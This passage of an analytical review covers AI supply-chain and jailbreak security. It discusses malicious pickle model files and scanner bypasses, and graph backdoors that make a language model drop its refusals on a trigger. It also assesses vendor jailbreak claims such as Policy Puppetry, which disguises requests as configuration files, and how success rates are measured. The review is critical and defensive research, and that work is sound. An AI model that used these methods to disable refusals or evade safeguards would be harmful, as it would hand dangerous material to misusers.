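| ReversingLabs, 2025 | No total | 2 | 2 working payloads, probably tests | Opened a reverse shell |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | 705,991 repositories | 3,960 uses of risky features | 91, including proofs of concept | Gave remote control, stole data or ran demonstrations |

Protect AI's 2024 scan flagged about 0.8% of models, roughly 50 times the rate at which Zhao and colleagues found malicious ones. Different definitions probably explain most of the gap, since Protect AI counted files that could run code, while Zhao and colleagues looked for code that did something suspicious. Their tool, MalHug, might also have missed some attacks. It used Protect AI's free scanner and another existing tool for its first round of filtering, so an attack that got past both may never have reached the later checks.

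In 2025, while promoting its own scanner, JFrog said that more than 96% of the models marked "unsafe" by Hugging Face's pickle scanning were false alarms, often because the scanner flagged a common Python function called getattr. Earlier academic work by Zhao and colleagues supports this claim. They found that getattr accounted for 3,775 of the 3,960 risky features they listed in models, or about 95%, and that none of those uses was malicious. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because Zhao and colleagues counted uses of a function and JFrog counted models. Whether the other alarms were false also depends on the definition, because a scanner designed to flag every file able to run code is right to flag a harmless one.

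A smaller academic scan found a higher rate, with 14 malicious models among 12,793, or about one in 900, according to *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026). The choice of models and the definition of "malicious" could easily explain the difference. None of these counts measures how many people loaded a malicious model or suffered harm.

### Backdoors in the computation graph

In October 2024, HiddenLayer announced ShadowLogic, an attack that hides a backdoor in a model's computation graph. The attacker edits the graph so that the model checks each input for a particular trigger and changes its answer only if it finds one. The file runs no commands on the victim's computer, so a scanner that looks only for dangerous Python functions will miss the backdoor.

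HiddenLayer added a backdoor to ResNet, a widely used program for classifying images. The altered model correctly identified 11 test photographs of dogs, tools and other subjects. When the researchers added a red square to the corner of each picture, the model classified all 11 as a tench, a type of fish. They also altered YOLO, which detects objects in video, so that it no longer reported a person when a cup was in view. A third backdoor made Microsoft's small language model Phi-3 produce a fixed sentence in response to a trigger word.

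A year later, in *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) used the method to switch off a language model's refusals. They calculated the average difference between the model's internal activity on 100 harmless prompts and on 100 prompts that it refused. The altered graph shifted the model's activity along the direction of that difference whenever the trigger appeared. Academic researchers had already shown that refusal depends largely on a single such direction, and HiddenLayer's addition was to build the shift into the model file.

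The altered versions of Phi-3 mini and Llama 3.2 3B answered 62% and 70% of harmful test requests, while the originals answered none. The backdoor slowed the models by only about 1.2%. The paper doesn't state how many requests the researchers used or how they judged the answers, so the rise from zero is more informative than the exact percentages.

HiddenLayer also claimed in 2024 that these backdoors survive fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model further for its own purposes. The later paper does not test this on language models. Schulz and colleagues called persistence "plausible" and cited an image-model experiment that HiddenLayer had described in Ring and Divyanshu's *Persistent Backdoors* (2025).

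HiddenLayer also overstated the novelty of ShadowLogic, which its 2024 press release, *A Novel Method for Implanting Codeless Backdoors in AI Models*, called a "groundbreaking discovery". *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) had already demonstrated backdoors hidden in a model's structure, which survived even retraining from scratch on new data. Neither HiddenLayer's original post nor its 2025 paper cites that work. HiddenLayer's contribution was to show that an attacker could add such a backdoor to a finished model file in a common format, including a language model, without any training.

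The change is hard to spot by eye. In a user study cited by *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added section in a model's graph. Schulz and colleagues recommend publishing a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each trusted graph so that users can detect any alteration made after release. The hash would not reveal a backdoor that the original publisher had inserted. An attacker also has to get the altered file into a company's system. Kellas and colleagues knew of no real attacks that exploited the ONNX format.

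### Huntr's bounty for model files

Huntr began paying for flaws in model formats in October 2024, when Protect AI's partnership with Hugging Face started. Huntr's *Submit a Model Format vulnerability* offered up to $1,500 for pickle and up to $3,000 for any other format. Researchers could submit ways to run code during loading, hidden backdoors, or other attacks. Huntr set each reward according to severity. The lower maximum for pickle makes sense because it was already well known that pickle files could run code.

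Under these rules, unlike those of its main programme, huntr could not promise a CVE or a publication date, so outsiders had less chance of checking the results. Protect AI said it had received more than 200 reports by April 2025 and used them to improve Guardian. Hugging Face's users benefited because Guardian scanned the site's public models, but only paying customers could use automatic blocking. Guardian also warned of Keras models affected by CVE-2025-1550 before the flaw became public.

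### Safer loading and the persistence of pickle

Pickle remained common long after safer formats appeared. Kellas and colleagues surveyed Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9% of the 16,661 repositories contained pickle files, and 21% of models were available only as pickle. Repositories with pickle files received more than 2.1 billion downloads a month. About 1.7 billion of these were from repositories that also offered SafeTensors, so many users may have loaded the safer version. Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026), in *SafePickle*, still described the distribution of pickle models as increasing.

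PyTorch reduced the danger of pickle files with a "weights-only" loader, which permits a short list of trusted functions and rejects everything else. The loader became an option in version 1.13 and the default in version 2.6. Ordinary malicious files that call a system command now fail to load unless the user or another library turns the protection off.

Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only in pickle format and found that 15.4% contained a model the safer loader would reject. Some libraries disable the loader, including Flair, a text-analysis library whose maintainers did so to make their models work. Pradhan and colleagues also found a way to bypass the loader.

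Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, a tool that works out which functions each library needs and permits only those. It blocked all 84 malicious models in their tests and loaded 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones. Ohayon and colleagues object that PickleBall is complicated to set up.

Vendors deserve only part of the credit for these improvements. People had publicised the dangers of pickle since 2011, and SafeTensors and PyTorch's safer loader were available before HiddenLayer published *Pickle Strike* in December 2022. Later vendor reports may have encouraged PyTorch to change its default, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. The vendors' influence is clearer where a report led to a specific change, as with the Keras flaw and the models that ReversingLabs found. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* covered HiddenLayer's demonstration of an attack on the Hugging Face service that converts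 older models to SafeTensors. Hugging Face now displays results from Protect AI's and JFrog's scanners beside its own.

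## Free scanners and attack toolkits, and how they fare in independent tests

AI security vendors give away some of their software, including model scanners, filters that check the text going into and out of a language model, and toolkits that send a model attack prompts and record its answers. Anyone can download these programs, so outsiders can check how well they work. Academics have tested the model scanners most closely. The scanners caught most malicious files that researchers already knew about, but some scanners missed every example of a new attack.

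### The tools and their owners

Matthieu Maitre's PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on uploaded models, inspired Protect AI to build its own scanner, ModelScan. PickleScan and two attack toolkits, NVIDIA's garak and Microsoft's PyRIT, came from outside the specialist AI security vendors.

| Tool | Maker and later owner | Purpose | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Matthieu Maitre | Looks for dangerous functions in pickle files | Open source |
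| ModelScan | Protect AI, now part of Palo Alto Networks | Looks for unsafe code in pickle, Keras and TensorFlow files | Apache 2.0 |
| Fickling | Trail of Bits | Takes pickle files apart and rates their safety | Open source |
| Promptfoo and ModelAudit | Promptfoo, which OpenAI agreed to buy in March 2026 | Test AI applications with attack prompts; scan model files | Open source |
| LLM Guard | Protect AI, now part of Palo Alto Networks | Filters prompts and answers | MIT |
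| mcp-scan | Invariant Labs, now part of Snyk | Looks for hidden instructions in an agent's tools | Open source |
| garak | NVIDIA | Sends attack prompts to a model | Apache 2.0 |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Sends attack prompts to a model | Open source |

The security consultancy Trail of Bits released Fickling to draw attention to the dangers of pickle, according to Kellas and colleagues, who used the tool in their survey of models on Hugging Face. Invariant Labs designed mcp-scan for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. An agent reads a description of each tool before using it, and mcp-scan checks those descriptions for instructions that an attacker may have planted.

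ModelScan, which Protect AI has advertised as the "most comprehensive" open-source model scanner, no longer covers the most file formats. Promptfoo's *Open Sourcing ModelAudit* lists more than 40 for its scanner, including ONNX and GGUF, which are missing from ModelScan's list.

Palo Alto Networks took over Protect AI in July 2025. ModelScan, one of Protect AI's two main free tools, received an update on 10 September 2025, according to TrustThink's *ModelScan* (2026), and has had at least one more since. The other tool, LLM Guard, has had no release since May 2025. Users had given it 3,200 stars on GitHub, according to Cankurt's *LLM Guard*. It offered 15 checks on users' prompts and 20 on the model's answers. One check replaced names and card numbers with placeholders before the prompt reached the model.

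Protect AI says it no longer maintains LLM Guard. Ben dates the closure to 9 July 2026 in *LLM Guard Is Archived*. He works for Grepture, which sells a replacement, but Cankurt also reports that the project has closed. People can still install LLM Guard, but Protect AI will not fix its bugs or train its prompt injection detector on new attacks. The licence lets other developers continue the work, and one group has published a maintained copy called LLM Guard Rails.

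### How a denylist scanner works

Without running a pickle file, a scanner can read the names of the functions that the file imports. PickleScan and ModelScan compare these names with a denylist of functions that attackers could misuse, such as the one that runs operating-system commands, and raise an alarm if they find a match. The check usually takes seconds, and most harmless models pass it.

A denylist can never be complete. Many Python functions can run commands, and others can load a second file or call any function whose name they receive. An attacker needs only one that is missing from the list. Python also has hundreds of thousands of add-on packages, and anyone can publish another. Pradhan and colleagues built one of their attacks from about 20 published packages that can run arbitrary code. Adding those packages to the list would stop that version, but an attacker could switch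 to a different package.

PyTorch's weights-only loader instead uses an allowlist of trusted functions. It blocks unfamiliar dangerous functions, but also blocks harmless models that need a function nobody has approved. It can still fail if an attacker has tampered with the code behind a trusted name.

ModelTracer, an academic tool, instead loads the model and records the program's requests to the operating system. This can reveal an attack that uses an unfamiliar function, but ModelTracer still needs a list of suspicious requests.

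### Results on known malicious models

Kellas and colleagues compared four tools, including their own PickleBall, on 336 models. They used 252 harmless models from Hugging Face, 82 malicious ones that earlier scanners had found there, and two more that they built to get past scanners.

| Tool | Method | Malicious models missed, of 84 | Harmless models flagged or blocked, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
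| ModelScan | Denylist of functions | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | Denylist of system requests | 40 (47.6%) | 0 |
| PyTorch's weights-only loader | One fixed allowlist | 0 | 95 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | Separate allowlist for each library | 0 | 51 (20.2%) |

One sentence in the paper says that ModelScan raised no false alarms, but the results table and another sentence both give 16.

ModelScan's nine misses show the weaknesses of denylists. Five models used functions that were not on its list, and three fetched their harmful code only while loading. In the ninth, an early end marker made ModelScan stop reading before it reached the harmful part. Python would have stopped there too, so that model was dangerous only if another program loaded it in an unusual way. ModelTracer watched for network connections, newly started programs and changes to file permissions, so it missed models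 that only read or wrote files.

ModelScan's true miss rate is probably higher than 10.7%. Most of the malicious models came from Zhao and colleagues' collection, which ModelScan had helped to filter, so attacks it missed were less likely to be included. The false alarm rates also depend on the choice of models. The weights-only loader caused problems far less often in the researchers' survey of popular repositories than in this test.

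Denylists can do very well against ordinary malicious files. Pradhan and colleagues ran newer versions of the scanners on 85 malicious models from Zhao and colleagues' collection. PickleScan and ModelScan each caught 84, while ModelTracer caught 63. These models mostly called well-known dangerous functions that were already on the denylists.

### What ShadowPickle's 63% counts

In July 2026, Pradhan and colleagues published ShadowPickle, a set of three new attacks. They added each attack to 1,000 popular text-generation models and ran five free tools on the altered models. They also tested the tools on 3,000 harmless models.

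| Tool | Strongest attack missed, of 1,000 | All three attacks missed, of 3,000 | Harmless models flagged, of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Fickling | 0 | 0 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch's weights-only loader | 961 | 961 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | 179 | 319 | 0 |

The paper's headline figure is a 63% evasion rate for the strongest attack. This is an average across five tools, which each checked 1,000 files and together missed the attack in 3,140 of 5,000 checks, so it is a poor guide to any one tool. The attack always evaded PickleScan and ModelScan, evaded ModelTracer 18% of the time, and never evaded Fickling. Leaving Fickling out would raise the average to 78.5% without any change to the attack.

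Fickling's perfect record is less impressive because it also flagged 94% of the harmless models. It flagged ordinary functions that PyTorch's own loader allows. Trail of Bits has written allowlists for some machine-learning libraries, but experts have to check and update them. Pradhan and colleagues wrote a patch for Fickling, which mostly changed its rating of harmless models from "likely unsafe" to "suspicious".

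The strongest attack works only if the victim installs a tampered software package as well as loading the model. Someone who can persuade a victim to do that may already be able to run code on the victim's computer, so the model file adds little. Pradhan and colleagues reply that model pages often tell users to install extra packages, but they found only 31 files listing such packages in the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories. The other two attacks work only if the victim turns off the weights-only loader, as some legitimate models require.

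The researchers believe theirs is the first attack to bypass the weights-only loader. But Promptfoo's ModelAudit already warns users about an earlier bypass, CVE-2025-32434, which affects older versions of PyTorch.

The paper's summary also claims that ShadowPickle evades ten scanners and four model-sharing sites, which overstates the results. Five of the ten scanners are the tools in the table, and one of them, Fickling, flagged every malicious file. The other five run on Hugging Face, where the researchers uploaded example models with clear warnings. The strongest of the three attacks evaded all five of these scanners. Hugging Face's version of PickleScan marked examples of the other two attacks as suspicious, while the scanners from JFrog and Protect AI missed all three attacks.

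Only Hugging Face scanned the uploads. OpenCSG, a smaller site, has a model scanner, but it didn't check the files. ModelScope and GitHub had no scanner designed for models. Users of these sites are less protected, but the attack didn't have to get past any defence there.

The free copy of PickleScan may also have done slightly better than its score of zero. It has a "suspicious" label as well as a "dangerous" one, and the researchers counted "suspicious" as a detection on Hugging Face but may not have done so when they ran the free copy.

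### The PickleScan flaws

Some bypasses come from errors in the scanner rather than gaps in its list. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) described three flaws in PickleScan, a free competitor to the model scanning JFrog sells, and recommended JFrog's products. JFrog had reported the flaws privately on 29 June 2025, and Maitre fixed them in version 0.0.31 on 2 September, well within the usual 90-day disclosure period.

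Two of the flaws arose because PickleScan and PyTorch read the same file differently. A misleading file name or a damaged archive could make PickleScan stop with an error, while PyTorch loaded the file and ran the code inside. The third was a gap in how PickleScan matched names, which led it to label some functions from a forbidden library "suspicious" instead of "dangerous". JFrog described this as a complete bypass of the check, although the user would still have seen a warning.

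The first two flaws are most dangerous when a company treats a failed scan as a pass. JFrog advised removing any model that a scanner cannot check. ModelScan makes this easier by returning different exit codes for a clean scan, an alarm and a failure.

JFrog's *PickleScan Bypass via File Extension Mismatch* (2025), a short technical notice, appeared on 21 September. JFrog published a longer post on 2 December and called the flaws "zero-day" vulnerabilities, a term that normally means no fix is available. JFrog demonstrated one of them with a "known malicious model" from MustEr, the account to which its own researchers had uploaded a test model.

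JFrog is a CNA, so it could issue CVE identifiers for the flaws and score them itself. It gave each one 9.3 out of 10, or "critical", under version 4.0 of CVSS. For the flaw involving misleading file names, CVE-2025-10155, GCVE's *PickleScan Security Bypass Using Misleading File Extension* (2025) also records two assessments by US government bodies:

- The NVD scored it 7.8, or "high", under CVSS version 3.1.
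- CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded a "partial" technical impact and said that attackers could not automate the attack. It knew of a proof of concept but no real attacks.

JFrog's score and CISA's entry seem to conflict because they measure different things. CISA's "technical impact" is how much control an attacker gains over the flawed program itself. The flaw makes PickleScan miss a dangerous file but doesn't let the attacker take over PickleScan. The attack is also hard to automate because the attacker has to wait for someone to choose the model and load it.

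JFrog scored what could happen after the file loaded, when the attacker's code would have full use of the victim's account. It also assumed that the attack needed no action by the victim, which is reasonable for a company whose systems download, scan and load models automatically, but not for a researcher who downloads a model by hand. The NVD assumed that the victim must do something, so its score of 7.8 is probably the better guide for most individual users. An automated forecast in GCVE's record puts the chance of exploitation at about 0.8%.

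JFrog also defended denylists in its post, arguing that strict allowlists slow developers down and encourage them to turn security off, while "a well-maintained blacklist, backed by a dedicated security research team" offers a better balance. The concern about allowlists has good support, since the weights-only loader blocked 95 harmless models in Kellas and colleagues' test, and some libraries do switch it off. The case for denylists is weaker, because JFrog's own scanner missed all three ShadowPickle examples on Hugging Face.

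Hugging Face's version of PickleScan caught two of the three because it combines a denylist with an allowlist and marks unfamiliar functions as suspicious. This approach also produces many false alarms, which JFrog had complained about earlier in 2025.

### What the paid versions add

Vendors present free tools as a public service. Protect AI, for example, said it invested in them to help users make "meaningful improvements" in their security. The tools have been useful to outside researchers. Zhao and colleagues built on ModelScan to search for malicious models, and independent researchers could measure its errors because they could run it thousands of times. Pradhan and colleagues could upload only a handful of files to test the commercial scanners on Hugging Face, partly because the site might have banned them for uploading thousands of malicious ones.

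Free tools also advertise paid ones. The download page for Protect AI's *ModelScan* recommends the company's commercial scanner, Guardian, to anyone who needs "comprehensive AI security". It says Guardian has the latest scanners, so Protect AI is open about keeping its newest detection methods for paying customers. According to the page, Guardian also supports more kinds of models, detects file formats automatically, lets customers block unsafe models from Hugging Face before they enter their systems, and keeps a record of every scan.

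The difference shows up with attacks that vendors have had time to study. PickleCloak, an earlier set of academic attacks, uses several methods to disguise malicious pickle files. In Pradhan and colleagues' tests, ModelScan missed all 57 files that used one of these methods. It also missed the single PickleCloak example that the researchers checked on Hugging Face, but Guardian caught it. Against the newer ShadowPickle attacks, Guardian did no better than the free tool. This is a very small sample for judging a commercial product, but it suggests that customers are paying mainly for faster updates.

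Many users can get better protection without buying anything. The free weights-only loader blocked every malicious model in Kellas and colleagues' test, and SafeTensors files contain no code to scan. Vendors' scanners are most useful for models that are available only as pickle files and need functions the loader rejects.

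## Demonstrations that one prompt breaks many models, or a new model on launch day

Outsiders could test free model scanners on thousands of files, but they can measure much less from vendors' best-known jailbreak reports. Some of these reports cover one technique tried on many models, and others cover a model released a day or two before the report.

### Policy Puppetry

HiddenLayer announced a jailbreak called Policy Puppetry on 24 April 2025. The technique disguises a forbidden request as part of a configuration file and sets it in a fictional scene. In *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs*, McCauley, Yeung and colleagues (2025) described it as "universal", meaning that it could extract any kind of harmful content from a given model, and "transferable", meaning that it could extract a given kind from any model.

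HiddenLayer also claimed that this was the first such technique since the "instruction hierarchy", training that teaches a model to put its operator's instructions above a user's. Academics had published attacks that transferred between models before developers adopted that training, so the claim covers only a short period. McCauley and colleagues did not report trying older attacks on the same models, the obvious way to support the claim.

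The discovery was partly luck. McCauley told TechSpective (2025) that the team found a bypass for ChatGPT 4o and was surprised when the same prompt worked on "practically all other models". HiddenLayer listed 21 models from eight companies:

| Company | Models | Needed "minor adjustments" |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 Preview, GPT-4.1, o1, o3-mini | o1, o3-mini |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | None |
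| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview |
| Microsoft | Copilot | None |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 (two sizes), Llama 3.3, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick | None |
| DeepSeek | V3, R1 | None |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5 72B | None |
| Mistral | Mixtral 8x22B | None |

The same prompt worked unchanged on 18 of the 21 models. The other three were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and the researchers had to rewrite the part of the prompt that contained the request for the template to work on them. DeepSeek's R1 is also a reasoning model but needed no adjustment. A variant that made models reveal their system prompts (the operator's standing instructions) did not work on the more advanced reasoning models.

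The evidence behind each "yes" is thin. McCauley and colleagues printed four example requests, about a biological weapon, uranium, a bomb and an illegal drug. They showed harmful answers from seven models and system prompts from two. They did not say how many times they tried each model, how many attempts failed or how they judged the answers. But they wrote that an extra disguise gave "more consistent results" for the worst requests, which implies that some attempts without it failed.

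Models marked "yes" in a table like HiddenLayer's can differ greatly in how often an attack succeeds. Kien Do, a developer at the security company Trend Micro, tested a different technique and found that every model that accepted the input was at least partly vulnerable. But the attack succeeded 15.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 0.5% of the time on GPT-4o mini.

McCauley and colleagues did not say whether HiddenLayer had warned the eight companies before it published the prompt. Articles in TechSpective and SecurityWeek (*All Major Gen-AI Models Vulnerable to 'Policy Puppetry' Prompt Injection Attack*) and by Tangermann (*Researchers Find Easy Way to Jailbreak Every Major AI*) repeated HiddenLayer's claims without a reply from any of the companies.

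HiddenLayer said the weakness was "difficult to patch" because it came from how developers train their models. The same post showed HiddenLayer's own security platform detecting the attack. If an outside filter can catch the published prompt, the developers could also have blocked it without retraining their models, although a reworded version might still have got through.

### Four meanings of "universal"

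A jailbreak can be universal across requests, models, developers or time, and the evidence that Policy Puppetry is universal is much stronger for some of these than for others.

HiddenLayer defined "universal" as working across requests. Anthropic uses the word similarly, for a method that "can very broadly bypass the model's safeguards". Davies (2025), who tests models for the UK government's AI Security Institute, sets a higher standard in *State of Jailbreaks*. He calls a jailbreak universal if it consistently produces accurate help with a harmful project that takes many exchanges. HiddenLayer's four examples include requests that developers try especially hard to block, but four requests cannot show that the technique produces "practically any form of harmful content". HiddenLayer also reported no test of a longer project.

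The claim about models has better support, because HiddenLayer named each one and published a prompt that anyone could try. However, no systematic independent test of Policy Puppetry seems to exist. *Policy Puppetry Prompt Injection* (2025) describes a developer's informal trial. He understood HiddenLayer's post to say that more powerful models required a certain disguise, but he found that even Claude 3.5 required it, and the answer he showed was incomplete. Research on older jailbreaks also gives reason for caution, since *PIG* (2025) compared 29 of them and found that the most successful ones differed even between Llama 2 and Llama 3.

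A prompt that works across developers is more informative than one that works on many models from a single company, because a company's models often share training methods. Policy Puppetry worked without adjustment on at least one model from each of the eight companies, though Copilot adds little as a separate case because Microsoft built it largely on OpenAI's models. If HiddenLayer's results are right, the weakness was common across the industry in April 2025.

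HiddenLayer provided no evidence that the technique would keep working over time, and nobody seems to have published a test of it on a model released in 2026. Results for other old or fixed prompts suggest that it would do badly. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compared four kinds of attack on two newer Anthropic models. Fixed templates did worst, succeeding in less than 3% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and less than 0.5% on Claude Fable 5.

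0DIN, which collects jailbreaks through a bug bounty, tested its catalogue on successive models and found that 130 techniques worked on Claude Opus 4.7 but only 11 on Fable 5. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 during the tests, so 0DIN called 11 a minimum. The large drop still suggests that many known jailbreaks stop working as developers improve their safeguards.

### Claims made within days of a release

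A new model attracts attention, and a vendor that quickly breaks it can share in the publicity. The main claims since July 2025 differ greatly in how much testing supports them:

| Model and tester | Delay | Access | Number of attempts | What the tester published | Developer's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, NeuralTrust | 2 days | Live API, no system prompt | Not given; three requests | Success rates and an outline of the method | None known |
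| GPT-5, NeuralTrust | 1 day | Chat version, no inside access | Not given; one request | Conversation with the harmful parts removed | General statement |
| GPT-5, SPLX | 1 day | Three system-prompt settings | Over 1,000 scenarios per setting | Scores and one example | OpenAI cited its own testing |
| Claude Fable 5, "Pliny the Liberator" | At most 3 days | Several AI agents | No count known | Sample answers and an alleged system prompt | Anthropic disputed it |
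| Claude Fable 5, 0DIN | At most 3 days | No details known | No count known | Number of techniques that worked | None known |

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Pignati (2025), in *Grok-4 Jailbreak*, reported that NeuralTrust had broken it by 11 July with a conversation in which no single message was openly harmful. The method combined NeuralTrust's Echo Chamber with Crescendo, a technique that Microsoft researchers had published in 2024. It succeeded in 67% of tests for a petrol bomb, 50% for an illegal drug and 30% for a toxin. NeuralTrust updated the page in October 2026, but SecurityWeek also gave the rates of 67% and 50% in its coverage of the jailbreak.

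These percentages are hard to interpret without the number of attempts. Two successes in three tries would round to 67%, and one in two would give 50%, but a rate of 30% requires at least ten tries. Pignati said the researchers tested the model by hand and counted an attempt as successful if the model gave step-by-step instructions for the requested item. This standard is at least clear, while HiddenLayer's post lacks a clear one.

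Three companies announced jailbreaks of GPT-5 within about a day of its release on 7 August 2025. Jordà (2025), in *GPT-5 Jailbreak with Echo Chamber and Storytelling*, tried NeuralTrust's method on a single request, for a petrol bomb, and recorded only "Successful instance observed". He described the test as a check of feasibility, and it supports no broader claim. Tenable (2025), another security company, also said it obtained instructions for an explosive. It needed four prompts, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI's new safety-training method* (2025).

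The largest of these tests was SPLX's *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025). SPLX ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios with no system prompt, with a basic one, and with one strengthened by its own product. It also gave GPT-4o the same tests:

| System prompt | GPT-5 security | GPT-5 overall | GPT-4o security | GPT-4o overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 11 | 82 | 29 |
| Basic | 43 | 57 | 52 | 81 |
| SPLX's | 55 | 55 | 94 | 97 |

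SPLX concluded that GPT-5 was "nearly unusable" for businesses without extra protection, and claimed that its own prompt brought the model to "enterprise-grade safety levels". But the lowest scores come from a model given no instructions, and a business would normally add some. Oddly, GPT-4o's security score fell by 30 points when SPLX added a basic safety prompt, and GPT-5's overall score was slightly lower with SPLX's own prompt than with the basic one. SPLX explained neither result and did not say how it calculated the scores.

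OpenAI did not confirm or deny any specific jailbreak. A spokesperson told SC Media that the company was "continually improving safeguards". Asked about SPLX's results, OpenAI said it had tested GPT-5 on StrongReject, an academic set of jailbreak tests, according to CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025). Microsoft, which sells access to GPT-5, had said its own testers found that the model had one of the strongest safety profiles of any OpenAI model. SPLX's chief technology officer replied that OpenAI and Microsoft had probably chosen tests irrelevant to industry. Both sides may have reported their results accurately, since they used different attacks, but outsiders cannot resolve the disagreement without SPLX's scenarios.

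The closest equivalent in 2026 came from an individual. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, and a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator soon claimed to have bypassed its safeguards to get harmful material on hacking and chemistry. Anthropic said the posted examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026). It also said no tester had found a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of testing. This second claim is compatible with 0DIN's 11 successes, because a technique can work on some requests without working on a wide range of them.

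The dispute had unusually large consequences. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5, and Anthropic disabled it for everyone. According to AIxploria's *The US Government Just Pulled the Plug on Claude Fable 5*, the government believed someone had found a jailbreak. Newswav's *The Full Story Behind the Fable 5 Suspension*, citing the Wall Street Journal, attributed the discovery to researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Both accounts are second-hand. When Anthropic restored the model, it added a filter that also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

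OpenAI gave outsiders less opportunity to test GPT-6 Astra on its first day. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reported that the company released the model first to a limited group of vetted organisations in September 2026. No AI security vendor seems to have claimed a launch-day jailbreak. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes the company's own tests with fixed prompts and longer conversations.

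### What one success leaves open

One answer that a developer trained its model to refuse is enough to show that the model's safeguards are not absolute. By late 2025 this was hardly news, because Davies and his colleagues had broken every model they had tried. They learned more from how long each model took to break. One took about ten minutes with an attack that was already public, while another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. Readers cannot tell two such models apart if a launch-day report omits failed attempts and hours of work.

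A successful attack may not show that the technique helped, because a model's answers to the same request vary. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests 100 times each without changing the wording. Even the stricter of their two judges counted at least one success for half of the requests. HiddenLayer and NeuralTrust did not report how often the same requests worked without their techniques, so readers cannot tell how much the techniques added.

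The harm also depends on what the model reveals. Davies found that breaking one model took about five hours for requests about biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other harmful subjects, because companies had concentrated their defences on the most dangerous ones. Getting a petrol bomb recipe, which is easy to find elsewhere, is therefore weak evidence that the same method would help someone make a biological weapon.

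HiddenLayer asked about a biological weapon but did not say whether an expert had checked the answers. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) found that attacks commonly failed by producing unhelpful answers, mainly because the attack itself had introduced irrelevant material. A technique that asks for a fictional scene could easily have this problem.

Many launch-day tests also use an API, where the safeguards may differ from those in a finished product. A company can add a filter that checks each answer before the user sees it, or review accounts for suspicious patterns over days or weeks. OpenAI announced in June 2025 that it had stopped state-backed groups from misusing its tools. Someone who needs help with a long project has to get past these checks repeatedly, while a researcher needs only one answer for a demonstration. HiddenLayer, NeuralTrust and SPLX did not say whether any developer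 had flagged or suspended the accounts they used.

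## Measured jailbreak success rates in vendor test reports

Some vendors run hundreds or thousands of automated attacks to estimate how often jailbreaks work, and publish the result as an attack success rate. The rate depends on the testers' choices as well as the model, so two careful teams can report very different rates for the same model.

### How a success rate is made

Testers start by choosing requests that a model should refuse. Many draw on academic collections such as HarmBench, which contains 400. A poorly chosen set can include many harmless requests. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a large jailbreak study whose 160 "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of the study's ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's rules if a model answered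 it. Models complied with 31% to 52% of the 160 requests without any jailbreak, probably in part because many of them were harmless.

The testers then choose an attack. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro blocked every harmful request when testers asked directly. But 98% to 100% of jailbreak attacks succeeded, so either figure alone would give a misleading picture of the model.

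The number of tries can matter just as much. Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of working on each independent try. Over 50 tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92.3%. A tester who measures success per attempt will report 5%, while one who counts requests that succeeded at least once will report about 92%.

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft found this problem in published research. One study reported a success rate of 89% for a new jailbreak and 31% for an older one. Its researchers had collected 392 answers per request for the new method and picked the most harmful-looking one, but collected only one answer per request for the old method. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests without a jailbreak to Llama 2, an old model from Meta, 50 times each. Llama 2 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of them. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks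 scored 88% on the same model, with a slightly different judge.

Settings also affect the measured success rate. The operator's system prompt can tell a model what to refuse, and "temperature" controls how random its answers are. In the tests on Llama 2, raising the temperature hardly changed the success rate for a single try, except at the highest settings, but it greatly increased the chance of at least one success in 49 tries.

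Finally, a judge decides which answers count as successful jailbreaks. Suppose 10% of attacks succeed, and the judge recognises 95% of the successes but mistakenly counts 20% of the failures as successes. In 1,000 attempts, the judge will count 95 of the 100 real successes and 180 of the 900 failures. The reported rate will be 27.5%, nearly three times the true rate, and about two-thirds of the reported successes will actually be failures.

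A judge's errors can also make one model look safer than another. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two models, and the judge classifies about 80% of the answers from each correctly. Yet the reported success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge tends to miss successes on one model and to count failures as successes on the other.

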